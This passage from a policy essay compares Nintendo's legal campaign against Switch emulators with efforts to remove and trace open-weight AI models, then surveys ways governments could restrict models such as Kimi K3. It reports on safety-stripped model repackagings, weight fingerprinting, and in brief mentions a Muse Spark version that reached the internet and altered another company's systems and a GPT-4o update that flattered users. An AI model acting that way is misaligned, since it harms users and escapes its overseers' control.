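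The $60 is roughly what Nintendo seems to have assumed in the Yuzu case. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Nintendo Weakens Emulator Upstart Yuzu, Setting Off Panic Within the Emulator Community*, Nintendo put the lost sales from more than a million early downloads of a *Zelda* game at over $60 million. That treats nearly every download as a lost sale at full price. But when British courts blocked piracy sites, users visited paid services only slightly more. If only one in ten people stopped from pirating a game bought it instead, *v* would be $6. Suing the company would still be worth about $1.1 million, again because of deterrence.

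Some evidence suggests that Nintendo thinks this way. When it asked for a default judgment against Jesse Keighin, the streamer who had shown pirated games, it did not seek the maximum damages. TorrentFreak's *Nintendo Seeks Damages & Broad Injunction Against ‘Pirate’ Game Streamer* described the aim as deterring Keighin and others. The modest sum the court awarded could hardly have been the main reason to sue.

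The model leaves out the damages a defendant actually pays. A company like Tropic Haze can pay a settlement, while a volunteer may have nothing worth collecting. Including them would widen the gap between the company and the fork.

### Why an enforcer may avoid a winnable case

The loss from an adverse ruling, *L*, can be much larger than anything at stake in the case itself, and it matters more to some litigants than to others. Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) distinguishes "repeat players", such as insurance companies, from "one-shotters", such as the victim of a car accident. A one-shotter cares about the result of the present case, while a repeat player expects many similar cases and may accept less money in one of them to get a better rule for the rest. Repeat players therefore tend to settle when they expect a bad rule and go to judgment when they expect a good one.

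Nintendo often goes to court over similar issues, while most emulator developers rarely do. In the example, the console maker should still sue the company unless an adverse ruling would cost more than about $37 million. Nintendo could easily lose more than that. According to Nintendo of America, it had sold over 139 million Switch consoles when it sued Yuzu's developers, and a ruling that emulators may decrypt games would have helped every later emulator. Sony took a similar risk when it sued Connectix, and it lost.

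Enforcement can backfire even when it never reaches court. After the RIAA's notice against youtube-dl, GitHub changed its review process and lobbied the US government for broader exemptions from the DMCA, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). The RIAA's failed notice against one program made later claims harder for other rights holders.

### One notice for a whole network

A takedown notice costs far less than a lawsuit, and the Yuzu judgment made later notices even cheaper because Nintendo's lawyers didn't need a new argument for each fork. TorrentFreak's *Nintendo Targets Switch Emulators Suyu, Nuzu, Uzuy, Torzu, and Sudachi* reports that by July 2024, Nintendo was arguing that the judgment's conclusions applied to forks based on the same code.

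GitHub's rule on large networks reduces the cost again and changes how many users find a substitute. Suppose 100,000 people get an emulator from the main repository in a network of 4,000 forks. The console maker has a 90 percent chance of persuading GitHub and a 1 percent chance of a setback that costs $5 million. Its notice has no deterrent value, and the gain per user stopped is still $60.

| Action | Share who switch, *s* | Cost, *c* | Net value, *V* |
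|---|---|---|---|
| Remove only the main repository | 0.99 | $5,000 | −$1,000 |
| Check and list all 4,000 forks | 0.9 | $800,000 | −$310,000 |
| Use one notice for the whole network | 0.9 | $10,000 | +$480,000 |

Removing only the main repository achieves almost nothing, because users can easily get the same program from a fork. Removing every fork makes them look elsewhere, and some give up. But if the console maker had to spend $200 checking and listing each fork, removing them all would cost more than it was worth. The rule for large networks lets the console maker remove every fork for close to the cost of a single removal.

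The share of people who switch won't fall far if people can still find the program on other hosts. Nintendo of America's complaint against Tropic Haze gives an example. After GitHub removed a program for extracting the Nintendo Switch's keys, Yuzu's website no longer had a working link to it. Nintendo alleged that Yuzu's team then sent users to another site that had one.

A takedown notice can cost a project money even if few of its users leave, because the project may have to move to its own server. Eden's developers warned that running one could become expensive and asked for donations, Android Authority reported.

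The model doesn't fit everything Nintendo does. Two Nintendo notices in November 2026 together removed only about two repositories. Either such notices cost Nintendo very little, or it gains something from them besides stopping users. Galanter's account suggests that a repeat player like Nintendo may benefit from a reputation for following through on its threats. A developer who expects Nintendo to pursue every copy may decide not to post one.

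### Cases that never become public

The table has 16 rows, but seven factors could combine in 128 ways even with only two values each. Many of the factors also occur together. An American company usually has a named operator, an income and a reachable host, so we can't tell from its closure which of them mattered. The comparisons can rule out simple explanations, such as income alone determining who gets sued, but they can't measure how much each factor contributes.

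The comparison is also limited to tools that entered the public record, either because a rights holder attacked them openly or because they became popular enough for people to notice that they had survived. If a small project closes after a private letter, outsiders may never learn why, and we can't count the programs developers decided not to write.

Private settlements hide some of the most useful information. *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, a later discussion of Galanter's argument, notes that repeat players may settle cases they expect to lose, "often with low visibility".

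The same work also describes the opposite risk, that a repeat player who gives in too easily may face higher demands in the next case. The terms of Nintendo's agreement with the developer of Ryujinx are secret, so we can't tell how much Nintendo paid, if anything. If it paid a large sum, it may have doubted that it would win in court, but if it paid nothing, the threat of a lawsuit was probably enough.

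Published rulings are a selective sample because litigants choose which cases to pursue. Galanter cites figures showing that the US government appealed only a tenth of the defeats it could have taken to the Supreme Court, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. A litigant this selective will tend to set favourable precedents. Nintendo's record against emulators may likewise reflect which developers it chose to sue as much as the strength of its legal theory.

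These gaps could bias the table in either direction. If many anonymous projects close quietly after a threat, anonymity protects developers less than the Popcorn Time forks suggest. If many small tools survive because no rights holder has heard of them, the table makes enforcement look more common than it is.

### "Not yet" and "never"

A tool that has survived so far may simply not have been targeted yet. Bunnei announced Yuzu in January 2018, and Nintendo sued six years later. In a table made in January 2024, Yuzu would have been listed as a survivor, and its large income and American company would have seemed harmless.

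Observers made a similar mistake about Yuzu's forks. Read Only Memo admitted it had expected Nintendo to more or less ignore them once Yuzu and Ryujinx were gone. Android Authority (2026) called Nintendo "surprisingly hands-off" towards the forks until February 2026, when the company sent notices against every Switch emulator on GitHub. Even before then, Nintendo had had thousands of copies removed.

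A long period without a lawsuit is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A tool with a constant 39 percent chance of being sued each year would still get through six years without a lawsuit about one time in twenty. Libdvdcss had gone about 20 years without a known legal challenge by 2022, but a tool with a constant yearly risk of 14 percent would also last that long about one time in twenty. Libdvdcss's record makes a higher risk unlikely, but it can't show that the risk is zero.

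The model suggests that a surviving tool's risk of enforcement can rise as other tools close, because users have fewer substitutes and each survivor becomes a more valuable target. In the lawsuit example, suing the anonymous fork would lose $420,000 even after an investigator had identified its developers. If so many other emulators closed that only half of the fork's users could find a substitute, instead of 90 percent, the same lawsuit would be worth $1.74 million. Nintendo could therefore have good reason in 2027 to sue a fork that was not worth suing in 2024.

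A rights holder's gain from enforcement usually shrinks as a product ages, but it may not disappear. Dolphin, for example, emulates the GameCube and other consoles that went out of production long ago. But in its complaint against Tropic Haze, Nintendo of America called the sale of older games on newer consoles an important market, and cited a remaster of the 2002 GameCube game *Metroid Prime* that had sold more than a million copies. Nintendo therefore still has something to gain by acting against Dolphin.

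Rights holders will probably never suppress libdvdcss, because fewer people buy DVDs each year, the library's source code is already widely available, and a French court could rule against them. Eden has survived so far but is more likely to be suppressed later, because it runs games that Nintendo still sells and Nintendo has already acted against it twice. Gangwar thought it almost certain that Nintendo would keep pursuing new Switch emulators with notices and lawsuits.

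## How copies of AI model weights outlast their removal

Like VideoLAN's DVD decryption library, an open-weight AI model can stay useful for years without an update. Someone who downloaded one in 2023 can still run it today, and it will perform as well as it did then. But most people get their models from a few large websites, so removing a model from those sites could matter more than removing a small program.

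### A file of numbers

A language model produces text by doing a long series of calculations on the user's prompt, using numbers called parameters, or weights. The developer sets these numbers by training the model on a large amount of text. A weights file stores them in tables. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a common format in which the file opens with a short list of its tables, giving the name, shape and position of each. The rest of the file is the tables themselves. A separate, general-purpose program reads them and does the calculations.

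These files are much larger than most source code. A model with seven billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes. Users often compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely, which makes it slightly less accurate. Bin Adil and Aamir tested a compressed copy of one such model, Mistral-7B. It took up 4.4 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary laptop.

Few websites will store millions of files this large for free. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* listed about a dozen services that accepted models from users in late 2023 and described the largest, Hugging Face, as a potential chokepoint for AI policy. Hugging Face had over 300,000 models in August 2023 and, according to Ritch (2026) in *Spanner*, 3,265,679 by November 23, 2026. People can still share models without a host, since BitTorrent was designed for large files. One of the listed services was itself a peer-to-peer network with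 no content policy and no known home country.

Having the file is not always enough to use the model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that the largest open-weight models require substantial computing power and expertise. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 gigabytes, far more than the memory of any single graphics card. Most people who want to run it would have to rent computers from a cloud provider, whereas an emulator like Yuzu needed only a decent gaming PC. A government could regulate those cloud providers as well.

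Copies of weights are also harder to recognise than copies of code. A fork of Yuzu usually keeps most of the original files and the identifiers of past commits, even after months of new work, but training a model a little further can change nearly every number in the file slightly. Bin Adil and Aamir compared Llama 2, a model from Meta, with a version that other developers had trained further. The two models scored 0.9998 on a scale where 1 means that the numbers follow exactly the same pattern and 0 means that they are unrelated. A host that compared hashes of the two files would still find no match, because hashes can identify only exact re-uploads.

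Copyright is a weaker basis for removing weights than for removing code. Courts accept that copyright covers source code, but copyright requires a human author, and courts have not settled whether weights qualify. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) consider it unlikely that they do. They also found that 61.4 percent of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. Anyone who follows the terms of such a licence may re-upload the model, so its developer would have no infringement claim even if copyright covered the weights. The anti-circumvention rule doesn't help either, because running an openly released model doesn't bypass any technical protection. Removal therefore depends mostly on the host's rules, unless a government passes a law for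 the purpose.

### Two models that left Hugging Face

Hugging Face had no content policy for such cases when an early dispute arose. In the summer of 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher, uploaded GPT-4chan, a model he had trained on posts from a notoriously hateful section of the message board 4chan. He had already used it to post more than 30,000 messages there. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, first offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the features that let visitors use it without downloading it. The company later blocked access altogether.

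Visitors could download GPT-4chan with one click for at least three days before the block, which did not affect the copies they had already downloaded. Kilcher had also built it from public materials, the open-weight model GPT-J and a published dataset of more than 130 million posts. Someone with enough computing power could therefore have made a close substitute without a copy of GPT-4chan. Yuzu's users could not have replaced the emulator this way if every copy of its code had disappeared.

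A copy of a second model, MPT-7B, outlasted the original. Ritch needed the model in 2026 to repeat an earlier experiment, but the version from its developer, MosaicML, was no longer on Hugging Face. The experiment could go ahead because another user's account still had a copy. Nobody is known to have tried to suppress MPT-7B, so this is weak evidence of what would happen if a host were looking for copies.

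### 2.4 repackagings for every altered model

The best data on how copies spread concern models whose safeguards have been removed. Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and other people publish altered versions that comply. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs, searched Hugging Face for altered models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. The researchers found 17,727 possible repositories and sorted them with OpenAI's GPT-5. They counted 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 repackagings, which are compressed versions of already altered models.

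The originals had an average of 2.4 repackagings each. Other people made about 1,800 repackagings of one producer's 192 originals, or more than nine per original, while the remaining originals averaged about 1.9. Many originals may have had none, and these could disappear from the site if their producers' accounts closed.

Most people who alter models do not repackage them. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 producers of altered models, 61 percent of whom had published only one, and at least 1,011 repackagers. Only 24 percent of producers did both. Repackagers convert models into several formats for different software or hardware, and seem to work from public pages without coordinating with the producers who published them.

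Copies also spread beyond Hugging Face, most importantly to Ollama, a program that runs models on a user's own computer. Ollama has its own online library, which Hugging Face does not control, and users can install a model from it with a single command. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended altered models. Of these, 43 percent mentioned Ollama in their instructions, and only 14 percent mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face.

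10a Labs concluded that removing an original model does little to reduce its availability, because repackaged copies remain. This is plausible, but the study did not test it by following models after their originals disappeared. Its main example is Triangle104, an account whose 936 repackaged models disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data. The researchers write that copies of these models persist elsewhere, but they don't say how many. It is unclear whether Hugging Face or the account's owner removed the 936 models.

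The count of 8,164 may overstate how well the models would survive. The researchers counted repositories, so a model that one account posts in three formats counts three times, although all three copies would disappear if the account closed. But they didn't search private collections or ModelScope, a large Chinese host, so they must have missed some copies. They also didn't check GPT-5's sorting against human judgments.

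By their count, three accounts, including Triangle104, had posted 52 percent of the repackagings. Without those three, the average number of repackagings per original would fall from 2.4 to about 1.1. Closing them would remove far more copies than closing three producers' accounts. The effect might not last, because repackaging is largely automated and someone else could start again from the originals. The largest of the three accounts already takes requests from users.

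Producers also release new altered models quickly. They published about 89 a month until late 2025, when a free tool automated much of the work, and about 338 a month afterwards. If a host removed every known copy in one month, hundreds of newly altered models would still appear the next.

### Tracing a copy to its parent

A host has to find a model's derivatives before it can remove them. GitHub can start with its records of forks. Hugging Face has a field for naming a model's parent, but uploaders can leave it blank and nobody verifies what they enter. Bin Adil and Aamir cite research that found no documented parent for more than 60 percent of models on the site.

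When uploaders do name a parent, they are usually right. Ritch checked 101 parents listed on Hugging Face against the weights and found only two that appeared unrelated to the model. A few other models were closer to a relative of the named parent. A model's description can also help identify its parent. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a simple program that looked for the names of other models in these descriptions. The program's first guess at the parent was correct for 54 percent of about 2,000 derivative models. But people who expect a takedown can leave the parent out of both the field and the description.

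Developers could instead put a hidden mark, called a watermark, in the weights before release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that ordinary changes such as compression and further training can make current watermarks undetectable. They also read the technical reports for ten popular families of language models and found no mention of watermarks or any other method of tracing copies. Some developers may use such methods without saying so.

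A fingerprint doesn't require the developer to prepare anything, because it relies on patterns already in the weights. The method in *modelDNA* works like this:

1. The program reads the list at the start of the weights file to find out where each table of numbers is.
2. It chooses sample positions using a fixed rule that depends on each table's role, layer and size, not on the numbers in it. Two models of the same shape are therefore sampled in the same places.
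3. It reads only those samples, which come to between 100 and 300 megabytes for a 15-gigabyte model.
4. It compares the samples with those from possible parents. Further training usually changes the numbers only slightly, so a derivative still resembles its parent, while two models trained separately have almost nothing in common.

The compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. In a test on 13 derivatives with well-documented origins, the program picked the correct parent every time and made no false matches in 107 comparisons with the wrong parents. Because the test was small, the true rate of false matches could still be almost 3 percent.

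Ritch's method can also compare models of different shapes. It expresses each model's weights as relationships between the pieces of text in both models' vocabularies, then measures the distance between the results. The distance is 0 for identical models and about 1.57 for unrelated ones.

| Relationship | Typical distance |
|---|---|
| Model and lightly compressed copy | 0.02 |
| Model and version with some further training | 0.14 |
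| Model and blend of it with other models | 0.15 |
| Model and heavily compressed copy | 0.26 to 0.53 |
| Model and version with extensive further training | 1.44 |
| Model and another trained to imitate its answers | 1.57 |
| Unrelated models | 1.57 |

Cost is becoming less of an obstacle to finding near-identical forks. Casper and colleagues considered it impractical to trace every model on a site like Hugging Face, because existing methods would require millions of comparisons between pairs of models. Ritch later estimated that comparing 1,000 models of eight billion parameters with each other would take about 17 hours and $30 of computing, excluding download time. A host already has the files, and to enforce a single removal it would need to compare each model only with the one it had removed. At three cents each, fingerprinting all 441,895 models that Hugging Face labels as text generators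 would cost about $13,000, although larger models would cost more.

### Where matching fails

In one of Ritch's tests, the method found 98.8 percent of true parent and child pairs when it was set to wrongly match 1 percent of unrelated pairs. If a host used that setting on all 441,895 text generators on the site, it could flag more than 4,000 unrelated models. With a stricter setting, the host would miss more derivatives, and if it had people review the matches, it would spend more on staff.

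A match may not persuade the people accused of copying, either. In 2025 an anonymous group reported a close statistical resemblance between a model from Huawei and one from Alibaba. Huawei denied copying Alibaba's model. Bin Adil and Aamir write that people argued for days about the group's similarity score of 0.927, until someone compared it with the scores of unrelated models, which ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7.

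Correct matches can also lead a host to lawful models. Suppose a host removes an altered version of a popular model and then searches for anything with similar weights. The altered version will closely resemble the lawful original, so the search will also find the original and thousands of harmless models derived from it. *Witness Overlap* (2026) notes that evidence of a relationship doesn't show which of two models came first. The host would need another test, such as checking whether each model still refuses harmful requests. Anthropic's notice to GitHub over leaked code similarly took down lawful forks in the same network.

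Other derivatives have weights that don't match the original's at all. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another's answers, so the new model can behave much like the old one without containing any of its weights. Extensive further training can also hide the relationship between two models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two older fingerprinting methods gave noticeably lower scores to some models after a lot of further training, while a newer method still gave scores close to 1.

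A host could compare the models' outputs instead. Ritch tried this with an existing method and found that the typical distance between an imitation and the model it was trained to imitate was 0.99. Unrelated models from the same company were closer, at 0.78, probably because a company trains its models in similar ways. A host using this method to look for imitations would therefore flag many unrelated models first. The result for imitations is only a rough guide because it comes from seven pairs.

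Image models are also difficult to place in a family tree. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) compared the fingerprints of 18 image models, mostly related to Stable Diffusion, with their known family tree. The correlation was 0.46, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

In all of these tests, most of the models' makers had not tried to hide anything. Ritch did not test the new method against deliberate disguise, and Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that a determined person can defeat theirs. Tse and colleagues still think tracing is worthwhile because it makes anonymous misuse harder. That seems right for the repackagers in the 10a Labs study, who generally keep the original model's name so that users can find it. A repackager who disguised a model well enough to escape the host's search would also make it harder for users to find.

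### Who a removal still stops

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that nobody can withdraw all the existing copies of a model's weights once they are public, but that removal from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face is "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users". A casual user may give up when the first link doesn't work, while a motivated person can look for a copy on another site or ask someone who saved one.

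In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and could encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for every user, which it could do because the model ran only on computers it controlled. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. Casper and colleagues report that this model is downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face. Many of these are probably repeat or automated downloads, but even a small fraction would leave far more copies than OpenAI could track down. If OpenAI published a safer version, people could keep using the old one.

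There is less direct evidence for the second statement, since no published study seems to have measured how many people stop looking for a model after a host removes it. The 10a Labs figures offer some indirect support. The number of new applications using altered models began to rise sharply in mid-2025, several months before the surge in new altered models and at about the time Ollama's library was becoming established. One family of altered models powered 30 percent of the applications, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to its place in that library. If application developers choose models largely for convenience, making a model less convenient to get should deter some of them. But other things also changed in 2025, including model quality, so the timing doesn't prove that Ollama caused the increase.

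If a host removed a model, that would therefore probably do most to stop people with little skill or patience, and only if the other popular sites removed it too. It would do much less to stop a criminal group with a technician. For the very largest models, many people who found a copy would be unable to afford the hardware to run it.

Because developers can't take weights back, some now delay releasing them. Z.AI, a Chinese company that helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, did this with GLM-5.3 because it was concerned about misuse. It first let selected security partners test the model in controlled settings, then gave more people access through its own servers. It published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Until then, Z.AI could have withdrawn the model from everyone.

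## Where governments can restrict open-weight models

Z.AI could delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights because it controlled every copy. A government can also act before publication, either while the developer is training the model or by stopping it from publishing the weights. After publication, a government can act against the websites that distribute the model, the businesses that sell services based on it, or the people who run it on their own computers. In 2026, American officials argued over most of these options after a Chinese company released the model Kimi K3.

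### The dispute over Kimi K3

The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published its weights on July 27. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, scored near the top of industry benchmarks, and was priced far below comparable American models.

Some American officials already wanted to keep such models out. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported four measures that the administration had considered in 2025:

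- The Commerce Department could add Chinese AI labs to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations on it.
- The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office could publish a security advisory about the labs, which would discourage companies from using their models.
- An executive order could let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.
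- The Commerce Department could restrict the models using its powers to protect domestic supply chains.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms to the Entity List in June 2026, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Unlike Nintendo, a government has reason to hold back because enforcement can damage its relations with another country.

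K3 revived the campaign. In the week before Moonshot published its weights, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused the company of covertly distilling American models on a large scale. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations. Moonshot denied the accusation and published the weights on schedule.

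American technology companies mostly opposed a ban. Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft signed an open letter defending open-weight models, and Lawfare later counted over 230 other signatories. Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed banning open models. He did want limits on chip exports and distillation, and safety tests for all capable models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, pointed out that everyone involved had a business interest. For example, Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and competition from those models lets Replit, a coding company that signed, buy AI more cheaply. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with K3.

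In August the White House completed a framework under which companies can voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the framework includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. By early December, no American measure appears to have stopped companies or individuals from downloading K3, and Congress was considering broader safety rules instead.

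### Training

A government can try to stop a developer from building a model by cutting off its supplies. It can order chip makers and cloud companies not to serve the developer, and require AI labs to prevent it from copying their models through distillation. In 2014, a court in New York similarly ordered American intermediaries to stop serving DVDFab, a Chinese seller of disc-copying software.

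Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that Kratsios said Moonshot had obtained advanced chips, both directly and through computing clusters in Thailand, and had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the administration's account. If Kratsios was right, Moonshot evaded both American export rules and Anthropic's account controls.

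Other experts doubted that distillation explained K3. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that Fable 5 had probably come out too late to affect K3's training. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, also thought distillation could not explain K3's performance. Ball's view is somewhat more credible because OpenAI would benefit if people believed that its Chinese competitors relied on copying. If Lambert and Ball are right, stopping distillation would do less to prevent a successor to K3 than the administration expects.

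Congress is considering bills to tighten chip controls, including the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. The bills could slow development of the next model but would not affect copies of K3.

### First publication

Before a model's weights are published, a government can prevent every later copy with one order to the developer. To stop DeCSS this way, the film studios would have had to find Jon Johansen before October 1999. Nintendo persuaded Ryujinx's lead developer to stop, but by then thousands of people had the code.

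A government has a lot of control over a closed model because one company holds the weights. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

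American export law has mostly not restricted published weights. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, a January 2025 rule controlled the export of certain closed weights but excluded those that developers had released publicly. A developer could therefore avoid the rule by publishing its model's weights.

The August framework also treats open models differently. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, uses Meta's Muse Spark to show the problem. During a security test, version 1.1 reached the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. That version was closed, but Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy argues that Meta should test version 1.2 as strictly as a closed model, if anything more so, because it could not recall the weights once they were published.

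Several American proposals would give the government power to stop a dangerous model:

- A House bill unveiled in July would let it shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.
- Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).
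- Anthropic privately offered Congress a draft with a narrower power. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes it as requiring a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
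- Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act in November. It would require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations and emergency powers against models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors released a discussion draft of the text on December 2, Targeted News Service reported.

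The effectiveness of an emergency power against open weights would depend heavily on timing. Under Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. That may be quick enough for a closed model or an open-weight model that hasn't been published. After publication, thousands of people could download the weights in that time, and an order to the developer would not affect their copies. The power would then be useful only if it also covered hosts and cloud companies.

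Governments also have milder options than a ban. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose releasing weights in stages as developers show that a model is safe. *Responsibility follows control*, from dri.es, argues that each rule should apply to whoever controls the decision in question, and that governments should rarely stop a developer from publishing weights.

None of these American powers would have let officials order Moonshot to keep K3's weights secret, because Moonshot is in China. The Chinese government could have. It already requires developers to submit a model to its internet regulator before offering it to the public in China, but that review checks whether the model follows political content rules, so a model that passes may still help a foreign hacker. Uren reported in July that Beijing was also considering export restrictions on open-weight models.

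China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. It would also simplify licensing for open-source exports. The exemption should cover K3's published weights. The controls would let the Chinese government object to later models before publication, but the simpler licensing suggests it does not want to end open releases altogether.

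### Hosting

Once a developer has published the weights, a government can order websites to stop distributing them. Hugging Face is an American company, so an American order could apply to it even when the developer is Chinese. Such an order is the closest equivalent to Nintendo's notices to GitHub, and like them, it would leave copies on other hosts. ModelScope, the large Chinese host, would have little reason to obey an American order.

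The host-liability order that the administration considered in 2025 would have gone further than a takedown notice by making hosts responsible for a security breach even if nobody had warned them about the model. Few hosts could guarantee the security of a file containing trillions of numbers, so most would probably have removed Chinese models without waiting for a complaint or a government ban.

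A host might also remove lawful derivatives of a Chinese model, because it would struggle to tell how much of the original's risk each one had inherited.

### Commercial use

Governments have the most power over businesses that offer a model to customers, such as cloud companies, makers of coding tools and sellers of office software. These businesses are easy to identify and have assets and lawyers, and most would stop offering the model if the law required it. Cases against companies such as Lime Wire and 321 Studios worked for similar reasons.

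K3's size makes this kind of control more important. Its weights would take up about 5,600 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Even at half a byte, they would take up 1,400 gigabytes, far too much for a home computer. Most people who use K3 therefore depend on a company to run it.

Governments could also apply pressure through K3's licence. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that a company selling access to models, with annual revenue above $20 million, must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. If Treasury sanctions barred Americans from dealing with Moonshot, large providers could not sign such an agreement. They might argue that the licence is unenforceable because copyright may not cover weights, but a cautious company would probably drop the model. Smaller providers would not need an agreement, so the sanctions might not stop them from using K3.

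An Entity List designation would be much less effective against published weights. Axios reported that listing Chinese labs would effectively cut off American access to their models without a licence, but the list mainly restricts what Americans send to a company. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, was already on the list when Hugging Face used its GLM 5.2 in July 2026. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that two American coding tools, Cursor and Windsurf, had also integrated Zhipu's models. The designation may have discouraged other companies, but it did not keep Zhipu's weights out of the United States.

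The Commerce Department has a more suitable power under its information and communications technology (ICTS) programme, which it could use to bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending data to Chinese services that run them. Other proposals included an emergency order against commercial transactions and warning letters from financial regulators. Congress could also restrict only the government's own use, as a Senate bill introduced in July would do for certain models (AIP's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026* (2026)). That bill is separate from Jacobs's proposal, which has the same short name.

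Informal pressure can also work. A source told Axios that the actual campaign was "slower and more durable" than a ban, and involved procurement rules, Entity List threats and public pressure on American companies. Voluntary standards can also become compulsory. The American standards agency published guidance on protecting sensitive government information, and defence contractors must now follow it under their contracts. A testing standard for AI models could spread from government buyers to banks and large companies without Congress passing a law.

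A company that drops K3 because it fears losing contracts has no order to challenge in court. By contrast, GitHub publishes Nintendo's takedown notices, so developers can see the legal claim and dispute it.

### Private use

People who have a model's weights and run it on their own hardware do not need a host or a cloud company. A government could criminalize possession or use, but it would have to find the users. When film studios went to court over DVD software, they sued the suppliers rather than ordinary viewers.

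A court ordered Lime Wire to disable file trading for people who already had its program. The company could do this because it still had a connection to their copies, whereas a developer that releases model weights has no such connection to the files people download.

Companies that use models privately on their own servers are easier to find than hobbyists. A ban could lead lawyers at a bank or hospital to have K3 removed from its computers even if nobody inspected them. It would have much less effect on a criminal group that already owned suitable hardware, and almost none on a person running a small model on a laptop.

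### Bans by name and bans by tested capability

A government must also decide which models its rule covers. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes two precedents under ICTS, neither of which depended on the quality of the product. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, because Russian law could force it to cooperate with the intelligence services. In January 2025 the department banned a category of technology for internet-connected vehicles if anyone under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction had designed, developed or supplied it.

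A capability rule would instead restrict any model whose capabilities exceed a set limit, whoever made it. Evaluators might measure, for example, how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon, or whether it can break into a protected network without human help.

Whether a ban covers derivatives depends on how it is worded. Suppose an American company downloads Moonshot's Kimi K3, trains it further on legal documents and sells the result as "CounselOne". A ban on models called Kimi would not cover it. A ban on Moonshot's products might not either, because the American company could say that CounselOne was its own product. The Commerce Department could extend the ban to anything made from Moonshot's weights, but it would have to prove that CounselOne was made from them. Comparing the two models' weights would probably show this after light training but might not after extensive changes.

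With a capability rule, evaluators could test CounselOne without knowing its parent.

| Model | Ban on Moonshot's models | Ban on Chinese-developed models | Ban on models that fail a capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Banned | Banned | Depends on the result |
| K3 re-uploaded under another name | Banned if someone traces it | Banned if someone traces it | Same result as K3 |
| CounselOne | Depends on how the rule treats derivatives | Depends on how the rule treats derivatives | Needs its own test |
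| American model trained to imitate K3 | Allowed | Allowed | Needs its own test |
| Weak model from Moonshot | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Weak model from another Chinese company | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |

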